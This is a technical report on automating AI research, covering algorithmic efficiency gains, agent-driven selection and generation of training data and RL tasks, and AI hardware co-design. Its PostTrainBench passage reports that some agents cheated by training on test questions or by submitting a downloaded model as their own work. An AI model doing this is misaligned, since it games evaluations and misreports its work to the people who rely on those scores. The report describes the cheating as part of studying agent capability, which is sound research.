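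However, small gains often overlap. Multiplying the separate results of Gundlach and colleagues' ablations predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured combined gain was 7.9×, about two-thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. With the same overlap, twelve monthly gains of 1.2× would produce about 4.3×. The speedrun avoids this error because each record must beat the last with all the earlier changes in place, so its 31× is a true total for that model. If the gains hold at full scale, even 4.3× a year would be a larger gain than any likely improvement in kernels.

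### The same problem beyond pretraining

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows how a search can succeed on its own test and still not carry over. Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably train a stronger one. The scoring rule set a floor at the weak model's own performance and a ceiling at the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers:

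share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

The agents did solve the problem they had, so the 97% was a real result, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method that scores high on a small problem may still rely on tricks specific to that problem's models and data.

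Post-training avoids part of this difficulty, because a company can test a new method directly on a large model it has already pretrained. METR expects improvements there to be cheap to verify, whereas confirming a new pretraining algorithm at full scale may take millions of dollars of compute. In the *Athanor* system, agents can already carry out some post-training research from start to finish with public data, for about $12,000 in GPU time and model use. *Athanor* (2026) reports that once the agents could run experiments without trouble, the clearest remaining limit was the diversity of their ideas. Prime Intellect's agents had reached the same limit in May, when they could no longer borrow ideas from people.

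## Training data

A better dataset can save as much compute as a long list of algorithmic changes. The agent that Karpathy ran on nanochat made about 20 improvements that together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth et al., 2026) reports that replacing nanochat's training text with ClimbMix, a public dataset from Nvidia, cut that time by 27%. People made that swap, but much of the work behind such datasets consists of short experiments that an agent could run.

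### From web pages to training tasks

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web. Extraction software takes the main text from each page and drops the menus and advertisements. Filters then remove duplicates, spam and other text that a model would learn little from. Someone also has to choose the mixture, which is the share of text from each topic, such as science or news. RegMix, one way to automate that choice, trains many small models on random mixtures and fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. Meng and colleagues' version used 128 small models and 24 topics.

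Language models can both sort training text and write it. The text they write, called synthetic data, includes worked solutions, textbook-style explanations and tidier versions of existing pages. Writing it takes compute, which is left out if only the final training run is counted.

Reinforcement learning needs a more elaborate kind of training data, called an environment. For a coding task, the environment contains the instructions, a working computer system with the relevant files, and a program, called a verifier, that checks whether the model succeeded.

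### One filter, step by step

DCLM-Baseline is a well-known filter that people designed. It relies on a classifier, a small program that learns to tell two kinds of text apart. Meng and colleagues adapted it to pick documents from ClimbMix, which contains about 400 billion tokens:

1. They collected examples of good text. These came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a public set of answers to instructions.
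2. They took ordinary ClimbMix documents as counterexamples and trained the classifier to separate the two groups.
3. The classifier scored the documents in the pool, about 553 million of them, and they kept the best 14.4 million, or 2.6%.
4. They trained a small language model on a sample of the chosen documents. In the agents' search described below, each such run used 880,000 documents, took ten minutes on one H100 and required roughly 10^17 FLOP.
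5. They repeated the training with different random starting weights and compared the results with models that had trained on random ClimbMix documents. They measured loss on held-out text and the average score on 22 tasks.
6. They repeated the comparison with larger models, up to 1.3 billion weights.

Training on the documents the filter selected produced a higher loss than training on random ones at all five model sizes, and it gave no clear advantage on the tasks. Nvidia had already curated ClimbMix carefully, so there was probably little bad text left to remove.

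The comparison by loss was also somewhat unfair to the filter, because the held-out text came from ClimbMix, and a random sample of ClimbMix resembles that text more than a filtered sample does. Loss is precise, but it always depends on which text the engineers hold out. Task scores are closer to what a developer wants, but they are so noisy that, for the largest models, the standard deviation between repeated runs reached about 5% of the score, roughly the gap between the best dataset and a random sample.

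Meng and colleagues then had language models write the selection rules. They tested 200 rules with four ten-minute runs each, which took about 133 GPU-hours, or $400 at $3 an hour. The best rule for reducing loss picks a third of the documents at random. To choose the rest, it draws documents in groups of three, scores them on features such as length and variety of wording, adds some random noise to the scores and keeps the highest-scoring document in each group.

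This rule gave a lower loss than every human-designed filter at every model size, but its loss was only 0.1% lower than random selection's for the smallest model and no lower at 1.3 billion weights. A second rule, from a search that used task scores, did 4.5% better than random selection on the tasks at the largest size, but that difference was within the noise. The agents could design filters cheaply, but the data had already been curated, which left them little to gain.

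### Data against models, 2019 to 2025

An experiment from September 2026 directly compared the contributions of data and models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger and uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

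The researchers trained models with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each budget, they varied the model size to find the best balance between weights and training tokens. Because each dataset had different text, they couldn't compare models by loss. Instead, they calculated compute-efficiency gains from the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English.

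| What changed | 2019 | 2025 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | OpenWebText and GPT-2 | UltraFineWeb and OLMo-2 | About 15× | 1.57× |

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes noise, because they ran each combination only once. A good dataset therefore seems to help most recipes by a similar amount. If so, one group of agents could search for better data while another searched for better architectures, without testing every pairing.

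However, compute savings don't necessarily multiply when scores add. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, about three times the joint gain. The product would equal the joint gain only if every doubling of compute added the same number of points, and evidently it doesn't. For the same reason, a forecast that multiplied the separate gains from automated work on data and on algorithms could be too high.

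The 12× figure also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText. Those sources probably help little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English, but The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding benchmark.

### Would the data gain survive at scale?

The largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, about three million times less compute than the ninety-day run on 10,000 chips. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens.

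The researchers give two reasons why the data gain might shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out something more useful, while a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also leaves too little text to train a large model. Keeping 2.6% of ClimbMix leaves about ten billion tokens, but a model with 70 billion weights would need 1.4 trillion by the same rule, so it would have to be trained on the selection about 135 times. Repeating text so many times gives worse results than using a larger, less selective dataset. Companies also train many models on far more tokens than the rule requires, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

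Dataset size matters more in larger training runs, though. If the 20-token rule is about right, OpenWebText's nine billion tokens were enough for every run in the experiment, so its small size did no harm there, but it would in a large run. As runs grow, the benefit of better filtering could therefore shrink while the benefit of more text increases.

The 3.7× figure probably understates the importance of model recipes. Much of the research behind them went into keeping large runs stable and within memory limits, which small runs hardly test. The researchers say these changes mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute. The figure also excludes savings in the cost of running a finished model.

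### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

In an essay for Epoch AI that came out before the experiment, Ho argued that it might be. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. But their algorithms don't look different enough to explain that gap.

Ho credits AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for data. Developers once trained models on web pages with little curation. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Supporters also note that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training method.

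Scale-dependent gains are the main rival to the data explanation. The algorithmic changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied explain all but a single-digit factor of the 22,000× improvement estimated for 2012 to 2023, which leaves little for data. But their figures and the 22,000× estimate are both based on loss on text, which can miss much of how better data improves task performance. Ho also doubts the data explanation, because some estimates of software progress that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast growth.

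Another objection is that data aimed at particular tests can raise scores more than ability. A student who has practised hundreds of similar questions will do better on the test than an equally able student who hasn't. If developers choose data this way, part of the measured data progress won't carry over to other work. Ho expects the true rate of progress to be only a little lower than the measured rate, because models generalise to some extent.

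Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, and that neither clearly explains the whole rate. But capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better. The distinction matters for automated research because agents can't supply the larger runs that scale-dependent gains require, but they might supply better data for runs of the same size.

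### Agents that choose data

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that past improvements in pretraining data look like the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent would change the data, train a small model and check its score.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could select training data for a model that answers questions about images. The agents chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 and had ten attempts. The model's average score started at 28.8 and rose to 37.1 when it was trained on the whole pool. With 10,000 examples, it reached 31.9 when they were chosen at random, 33.3 with the best method that people had published for the task, and 33.7 when Claude Code chose them. Claude Code therefore got 59% of the full improvement from 1.5% of the data.

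The agents rarely crashed, but they searched narrowly. Once a policy worked, they mostly adjusted it, for example by taking a few hundred more examples from one source. Giving them a list of other strategies or a set of research papers didn't raise their best score. When Kang and colleagues required the agent to adapt a published method on every attempt, its best result rose to 34.9, beating two published methods that used ten times as much data. The winning policy selected examples the model found hard, then removed the very hardest, which were often just noisy. But the requirement mainly made the agent take bigger risks, and it also produced runs as low as 32.6.

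Improving several abilities together is harder. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents picked public data to fine-tune small models for mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance. The agents had five rounds and saw scores from one set of tests, while a separate, hidden set measured the final result. In the round of each run with the best visible scores, Claude Code with Opus 5 had improved the models by an average of 2.3 points on the hidden tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had improved them by 0.6, and the third agent had made them 0.3 points worse.

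Those averages combine gains in some subjects with losses in others. Training data from Claude Code raised one model's medicine score from 24% to 38% but lowered the mathematics scores of two of the three models by more than four points. The model that improved so much in medicine had often failed to end its answers properly, so part of its gain may have come from better formatting. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the best round wasn't the last.

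Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *RSIBench-Data*, where four agents created training data for a larger model, with 35 billion weights. The agents beat their first valid attempt in 14 of 24 settings. But of the searches that continued past their best result, 78% ended with a worse one. A developer can keep the best version, so the later attempts waste compute without making the model worse. The declines suggest the agents were partly guessing.

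In early 2026, agents that controlled all of post-training still fell well short of companies' own teams. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model and ten hours on an H100 to improve the model's score on one benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' makers had released. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%.

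The makers had used far more compute and wanted models that were good at everything, but the agents could beat them on a single narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. This kind of reward hacking is easy in data work because the most effective training set for passing a test is a copy of the test.

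### Agents that write tasks

In recent years, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of new environments. Software can already produce them in large numbers. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments with their own databases. When the generated code failed to run, the pipeline sent the error back to the language model to fix. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other systems. One uses separate agents to build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. Another creates repair tasks by deliberately breaking working systems.

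Code that runs doesn't guarantee a useful task. If the verifier checks only that an answer file exists, training will reward a model for writing a file of nonsense. The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard, since many reinforcement learning methods learn by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that six attempts include at least one success and one failure is

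1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

This is 97% when p is 0.5 but only 26% when p is 0.95. The model would learn nothing from most of the compute spent on the easier task.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well agents meet these standards. Each agent saw an existing task and records of a target model attempting it, then had 45 minutes to write a new task that would exercise the same weaknesses. The new task qualified only if the target model solved it in one to four of six attempts. A separate model then used the records of those attempts to judge whether the task exercised the right weaknesses. It also checked for eight defects, such as answers left where the solver could find them or an old task with the names changed.

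Only 15–25% of the tasks had the right difficulty, and no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit the right difficulty most often, but more than half of those tasks had a disqualifying defect. Staying close to the original task makes its difficulty easy to match but tends to produce a copy.

When Luo and colleagues extended Kimi K3's time limit to three hours, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, mainly because it got the difficulty right more often. An agent can't work out the difficulty by reasoning alone; it has to run the target model, check the success rate and adjust the task. The cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62, although neither figure includes the cost of running the target model.

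At $12 each, 100,000 usable tasks would cost $1.2 million, a tiny fraction of the billions that leading companies spend on data. But these tasks were variations on ones that experts had already designed. Luo and colleagues also didn't train a model on them, and training on a task that passes every check may still not fix the weakness the task targets.

### When there is no better human data

Most of the gains so far came from finding or copying good human work. The datasets in the September experiment were largely selected from the same web crawl, so better filtering can only draw on a limited supply. Companies now pay specialists for new material. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. If AI systems become better than the specialists, their work will stop helping too.

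Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into quantity (more of the same data), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills missing from the data). Forethought doesn't expect quantity to hold back software research much, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

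Data quality is a bigger problem. A developer can get good data from experts and existing software up to the level of the best humans. Above that level, AI has to construct the data itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each example. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but expects progress to be slower.

The coverage problem includes what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, since models need many more examples than people do to learn something new. Developers would have to generate a lot of varied text about the invention or find a training method that needs fewer examples.

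Forethought argues that these problems will delay progress but won't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If the lack of human data made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each would still take less time than the one before.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by half at every step, multiplying the times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, each of the three advances would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Nobody has measured which case is more realistic. One reason to expect growth is that Luo and colleagues' agents had to run the target model repeatedly to judge a task's difficulty, and those runs will cost more as tasks get longer. But Kimi K3 wrote about three times as many usable tasks with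 its longer time limit at nearly the same price per task, so costs weren't yet rising steeply.

Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a rapid, software-driven acceleration, and it notes evidence that the effect could be small. Data in many areas has been approaching the level of top experts for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, passing that level may not matter much.

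That argument is about the period after AI can match human researchers. Forethought is less confident about the period before, when data bottlenecks "might significantly delay" the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but few records show how good researchers decide which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may need separate environments for most parts of a researcher's job. An environment for fixing bugs can run a test in seconds, but in one for choosing research directions, it may take months to tell whether a choice was good.

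## Designing chips, memory and networks around AI workloads

A company can use better kernels, algorithms and data on chips it already owns. Co-design goes further, with engineers developing models, software, processors, memory and networks together so that each suits the others. This can raise limits that software can't, such as how fast a chip can read its memory. But Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI+HW 2035* that AI models change over months and hardware over years. A workload can change before the chip designed for it is ready.

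### Why chips wait for memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's weights again. They also read the attention cache, which stores two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for every earlier token so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

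Take a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. With 16-bit numbers, every token adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

to the cache. Four H100s can together read 13.4 trillion bytes and perform about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The table shows the least time they need to write one token after a prompt of 90,000 tokens.

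| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | 140 billion bytes | 10.4 milliseconds |
| Read the attention cache | 29.5 billion bytes | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Do the arithmetic | 376 billion FLOP | 0.1 milliseconds |

The arithmetic takes less than 1% as long as the reading, so chips with twice the peak rate would write the reply no faster.

Serving several users at once helps less with long prompts than with short ones, because the users share the weights but each needs a separate cache. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, enough for the weights and six of these caches. With six users, reading from memory still takes about 40 times as long as the arithmetic. If each conversation had only 1,600 tokens, about 340 users would fit, and reading would take twice as long as the arithmetic. Agents, which accumulate long records of their own work, therefore put far more strain on memory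 than short chats do.

The links between chips add another delay. When four chips share every layer, they typically have to combine partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, quotes about 10 microseconds per exchange on real systems, which adds up to 1.6 milliseconds per token, about 17 times as long as the arithmetic takes. Each message is only about 16 kilobytes per user, so most of the wait is a fixed delay that more bandwidth would hardly shorten. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that designers built these networks for training, where messages are large and bandwidth matters more.

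Ma and Patterson also report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### What software can change within weeks

Engineers can reduce data movement without changing the chip. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would let the four H100s hold 12 of the long conversations, provided the lost precision doesn't harm the answers. Larger savings come from the model's architecture. In Llama, eight attention heads share each key and value. If every head had its own, one long conversation would need a 236 GB cache, which wouldn't fit beside the weights. But engineers usually have to wait for the next training run to change how heads share keys and values.

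Another quick change is to split prefill from decode. Prefill, unlike decode, is limited by arithmetic. The 90,000-token prompt takes the four H100s about six seconds of arithmetic at peak rate, while reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds. If the same chips do both jobs, one long prompt can hold up everyone waiting for a next token. Disaggregated serving assigns the two phases to separate groups of chips, which can be ordinary GPUs. The prefill group then has to send its 29.5 GB cache to the decode group, which takes about 0.6 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link, so the split helps only if the network is fast enough.

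Software can also improve collective communication, in which every chip in a group exchanges data. In an all-gather, for example, each of eight chips starts with one piece of data and ends with all eight. The chips can form a ring and pass pieces to their neighbours, which takes seven steps. Or they can swap everything they hold with a partner, then with a chip from another pair, then with a chip from the other half. This takes only three steps because the amount of data each chip holds doubles every time. Both schedules deliver the same amount of data to each chip, but each step adds a fixed delay, so the second schedule has three delays instead of seven. However, it needs fast links between distant chips, which the ring doesn't.

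The best schedule therefore depends on the network and the message size, and engineers can use a solver to choose it. They specify the exchange, a map of the network and a goal, and the solver works out which piece of data should cross which link at each step. *MCCL* (2026) traces several generations of these tools. SCCL used a logic solver, TACCL used a rough sketch from engineers to narrow the search, and ForestColl builds schedules from trees of links with a method that stays manageable on larger networks. The resulting schedules need no new hardware, and *PCCL* (2026) explains how to translate its own into a format that existing GPU systems can run.

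The survey *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) reports that one such tool achieved up to 3.18 times the bandwidth of RCCL, AMD's standard library, on a GPU test system. If communication took up 20% of a training step, this gain would make the whole step about 1.16 times as fast. But the search gets much harder as chips are added, and very large clusters still need experts to tune the schedule together with the rest of the network.

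These solvers don't use language models. The ability of language models to write communication code had received little attention until *CommBench* (2026) introduced the first broad benchmark in August. In related work, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) used an evolutionary search with a language model to improve the code that spreads a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs. The new code balanced the load as well as a company's proprietary version and was 13 times as fast. It took 1.5 milliseconds, which saves about 18 milliseconds each time the load shifts. The saving matters only if a company rebalances very often, and the test used a simulator.

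### What needs new silicon

Software can't make memory deliver data faster. A single GPU from Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation reads up to 22 trillion bytes per second. At that rate, it could read the weights and cache in the example in 7.7 milliseconds, faster than all four H100s together. It uses HBM4, the latest type of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the HBM3 that came out in 2022.

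High-bandwidth flash shows how long a new kind of memory takes to develop. It stacks the flash chips used in solid-state drives, and Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, with similar read bandwidth. However, each read takes microseconds to begin and repeated writing wears out the cells, so it could store weights but not a cache that grows with every token. The memory company SanDisk introduced the idea in early 2025, and *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (August 2026) was still assessing whether it would work as a GPU's main memory, with power delivery and heat among the obstacles.

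Stacking memory directly on the processor would shorten the path data travels, but it leaves less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running such a processor slowly, which slows decode only slightly because the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode.

### How an automated search designs an accelerator

Automated research can speed up the choice of what to build. Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026), in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, describe a search at Microsoft Research that works as follows:

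1. The engineers define 15 parameters, including the number of cores, the size of the matrix units and the capacity of each on-chip cache.
2. They fix a budget for the chip's area and for the length of its edge, where connections to memory attach.
3. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program that proposes designs.
4. A simulator finds a good way to run nine matrix multiplications on each design and estimates how long they take.
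5. A cost model divides each time by a reference time and averages the ratios, giving more weight to operations that take up more of the workload.
6. The agent studies the results, revises its program and tries again for up to 12 rounds. The best design within the budget wins.

In one run, the agent assumed that the caches were larger than necessary and cut them to make room for more cores. The simulator showed that the largest operations got slower, so the agent reversed the change.

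Sharan and colleagues also hid the names and meanings of the 15 parameters from the agent. It then needed an average of 194 simulations per run instead of 58, and its designs were worse. Adding a second agent to criticise the search recovered most of the loss. Knowledge of hardware evidently reduced the number of simulations needed, but on this fairly easy problem a careful search could do almost as well without it.

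Google's FAST did much the same without a language model. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes how FAST changed the chip, the compiler's decisions and the schedule together. Each search ran 5,000 trials, and each trial took ten minutes to two hours. One design for an image-recognition model had half the memory bandwidth of Google's TPU v3 but four times the on-chip memory. Intermediate results could therefore stay on the chip, which raised the model's arithmetic intensity from 63 to 383 FLOP per byte, enough to make it compute-bound.

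Newer searches cover more of the system. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches over types of memory as well as processors, with separate chips for prefill and decode. In *ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026), agents combine existing chips and networks into a data centre with a fixed power supply.

| Search | Best modelled result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FAST (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.7× performance per watt with a chip for each model; 2.4× with one chip for five models | TPU v3, modelled on the same newer manufacturing process |
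| MemExplorer (Wu and colleagues) | 3.23× tokens per joule in prefill, 2.72× in decode | H100 |
| ArchAgent (Emani and Manjusha) | 1.93× speed on a mix of AI and scientific work | H100s throughout |
| Microsoft's search (Sharan and colleagues) | 5.4% less time on nine matrix multiplications | H200, modelled |

All of these gains were estimated with models of hardware, and the largest depend on generous comparisons. *MemExplorer* includes types of memory that aren't sold yet, and using them improved tokens per joule by 1.71× over the same search with commercially available memory. Emani and Manjusha's winning system includes Nvidia's newer B200, so part of its lead over the H100 comes from a newer generation of chips. The Microsoft comparison is fairer because the search couldn't change main memory bandwidth, but the gain is small partly for the same reason, since that bandwidth is the most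 important limit in decode.

### The idea factory

Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants to automate invention as well as parameter tuning. He estimates that a well-funded company explores only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per chip generation. His proposed "idea factory" would consider 10,000 candidates a week.

Language models would receive a description of a bottleneck and propose mechanisms to remove it. Basic reasoning checks would leave 2,000 candidates, and a panel of AI reviewers would cut those to 500. About 100 would go through an analytical model, 20 through a simulator that an agent writes for the purpose, and five through an established simulator. One or two would advance towards production. Measurements from chips already in data centres would correct the models and reveal the next bottleneck.

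To test the first stage, Sankaralingam had a language model extract problems from 95 recent papers on computer architecture without revealing the solutions. A second model proposed five solutions to each. A third judged that 232 of the 475 proposals matched the published mechanism and that another 239 were sound alternatives. (Elsewhere the paper gives 165 runs and a lower rate of matches.)

The result shows that language models can quickly produce plausible mechanisms, but not that the mechanisms work, because the judge only read them. Sankaralingam also argues that formulating the right problem is the scarce skill in architecture, yet people had already formulated the problems in all 95 papers. The experiments don't test the proposal's promise of designs two to three times better than human ones. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, he calls the idea a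 hypothesis that needs stress-testing.

### Did the industry miss two obvious ideas?

Sankaralingam argues that between 2017 and 2024 chip companies overlooked two opportunities, disaggregated serving and better collective communication, even though both were knowable years earlier.

The argument is stronger for disaggregated serving. A roofline calculation is enough to show that prefill and decode need different hardware, yet companies kept selling one kind of chip for both. *Splitwise*, the paper that formally described the split, appeared at a conference in 2024. According to Sankaralingam, using different hardware for each phase could have increased throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times. He blames incentives, saying that academics lacked data from real deployments and companies preferred to sell a single product.

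But a bottleneck can be easy to calculate long before anyone knows that it will matter. Before large language models, a single chip could usually handle inference, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Google's FAST roughly shows what an automated search would have found before then. Its 2021 workloads were image recognition, reading text in images, and BERT, a language model that processes its whole input at once and doesn't write replies. More trials would not have helped FAST discover that decode needs its own chip, because nobody had given it a model that decodes. People have already supplied that idea to today's searches. For example, Emani and Manjusha's system lets agents label part of a data centre "prefill" or "decode".

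The right hardware was still not obvious once everyone knew about the split between prefill and decode. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill. According to the online note *rubin cpx*, it used cheaper GDDR7 memory because prefill needs little bandwidth. A retrospective written that year might have listed the chip among the obvious ideas, but by its March 2026 conference, Nvidia had dropped it from the line-up in favour of decode hardware from the start-up Groq. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that customers' priorities had moved from long prompts to fast responses, and that a similar prefill chip may return in a few years.

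Groq's design also gives some reason to doubt the claim that architects lacked imagination. About a decade ago, Groq chose to keep models in fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson count its design among those that large language models soon outgrew, because the chips had too little memory. The design became attractive again for use alongside GPUs. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) dates Nvidia's licence to December 2025, and Nvidia reported full production the following August. Eight months is very fast for hardware, and it was possible because the underlying design already existed.

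The case that collective communication was a missed opportunity is much weaker. Sankaralingam calls it one in the abstract but discusses only prefill and decode in the historical section. Researchers, including some at Microsoft, had been building schedule synthesizers since about 2020, and chip makers had tuned their own libraries by hand. Ma and Patterson's point about latency supports the narrower criticism that companies kept designing networks for the large messages of training after decode had begun to need small ones delivered quickly.

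A fair test of the argument would also count the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. A factory that proposed disaggregated serving in 2019 would have proposed thousands of other ideas that week and would have needed a reason to rank this one first. Sankaralingam answers that faster design reduces the need to predict workloads, since architects could respond to current ones. That would help, but manufacturing would still take many months after the design was done.

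### How far to trust the simulator

Automated idea generation is only as useful as the tests that evaluate the ideas, and hardware simulators are slow and imperfect. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *ArchAgent*, used AlphaEvolve to design rules for managing a processor's cache. A single full simulation could take more than 12 hours, and some with several cores took two to four days. The team therefore searched with much shorter simulations and checked the best rules on longer ones, where some of the gains disappeared.

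The search still improved the simulated processor. It beat the best earlier rule by 5.3% on traces of Google's own workloads, but by only 0.9% after 18 days on a standard benchmark that researchers had competed over for years. As with kernels, the larger gain came where people had done less tuning.

One early winner appeared 3–4% faster because the simulator was dropping some of its data. The winning rule let some data skip the cache on the way to main memory, which the simulator didn't support, so that data vanished and the simulated processor had less work to do. The code included a check for this, but the compiler removed it when the engineers turned on the optimisations they needed for speed. The mistake produced no wrong output, because the simulator only replays a record of memory accesses and never computes an answer.

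Ordinary simulator errors matter too, since a search tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. FAST's simulator was within about 8% of a real TPU v3 on average. Zhang and colleagues compared their designs with a simulated TPU instead of a real one, so that errors common to both would cancel out. This works less well for a design very unlike the chip used to calibrate the simulator. In one test, Emani and Manjusha's model predicts 109 tokens per second per user, while published measurements range from 60 to 150. A range that wide is a weak check on a claimed gain of 1.93×. Their model also leaves out network congestion and the time to send caches from prefill to decode chips, and these omissions could make a divided system look better than it is.

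Sankaralingam proposes using measurements from deployed chips to reduce these errors, but acknowledges that no such measurements exist for the first generation of an unfamiliar design. A design that does well in simulation must still be turned into a working circuit. In *AIChipBench* (2026), the best agents scored only about 25 out of 100 at writing circuits for AI accelerators.

### Limits that better designs can't remove

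The size of a processor die limits how much memory can connect to it. Wu and colleagues explain that the machines that print chips can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. If memory connects along the two long edges, 66 millimetres of edge are available, and each HBM4 stack needs about 15, so one die has room for only four stacks, however much power is available. Nvidia's Rubin has eight because it joins two large dies in one package. This requires advanced packaging, which mounts the dies and memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Only a few companies can do it at scale.

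Memory is also scarce. Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, as taller stacks grew harder to make, and that prices for all kinds of memory surged in 2026. The density of ordinary memory chips is also improving more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the latest will take more than ten. A smaller attention cache can let each stack serve more users, and a chip like the Rubin CPX can use another type of memory, but neither increases the number of memory chips factories produce.

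Sankaralingam suggests making specialised chips on older manufacturing processes to avoid the queue for the newest factories. The older processes have spare capacity and turn a finished design into silicon in three to four months instead of six to nine. This would ease the shortage of processors, but his plan still relies on standard high-bandwidth memory and packaging, so the chips would compete with Nvidia's for the same memory stacks.

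## Chip layout and circuit design

Once architects have chosen a chip design, other engineers turn it into a pattern that a factory can print. Conventional software already does much of this work and scores the results, so the task suits automated search. But even a better layout brings no benefit until the chip is made.

### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do and how much power and area it may use. Architects choose the main parts, sometimes using the searches described in the previous section. Engineers then describe how each part behaves in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Synthesis software translates this code into logic gates and a list of the connections between them.

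Physical design gives every component a position, and routing software then draws the wires between them. The large components, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory, and the small ones, called standard cells, contain a few gates each. Tape-out is when the company sends the finished layout to the factory.

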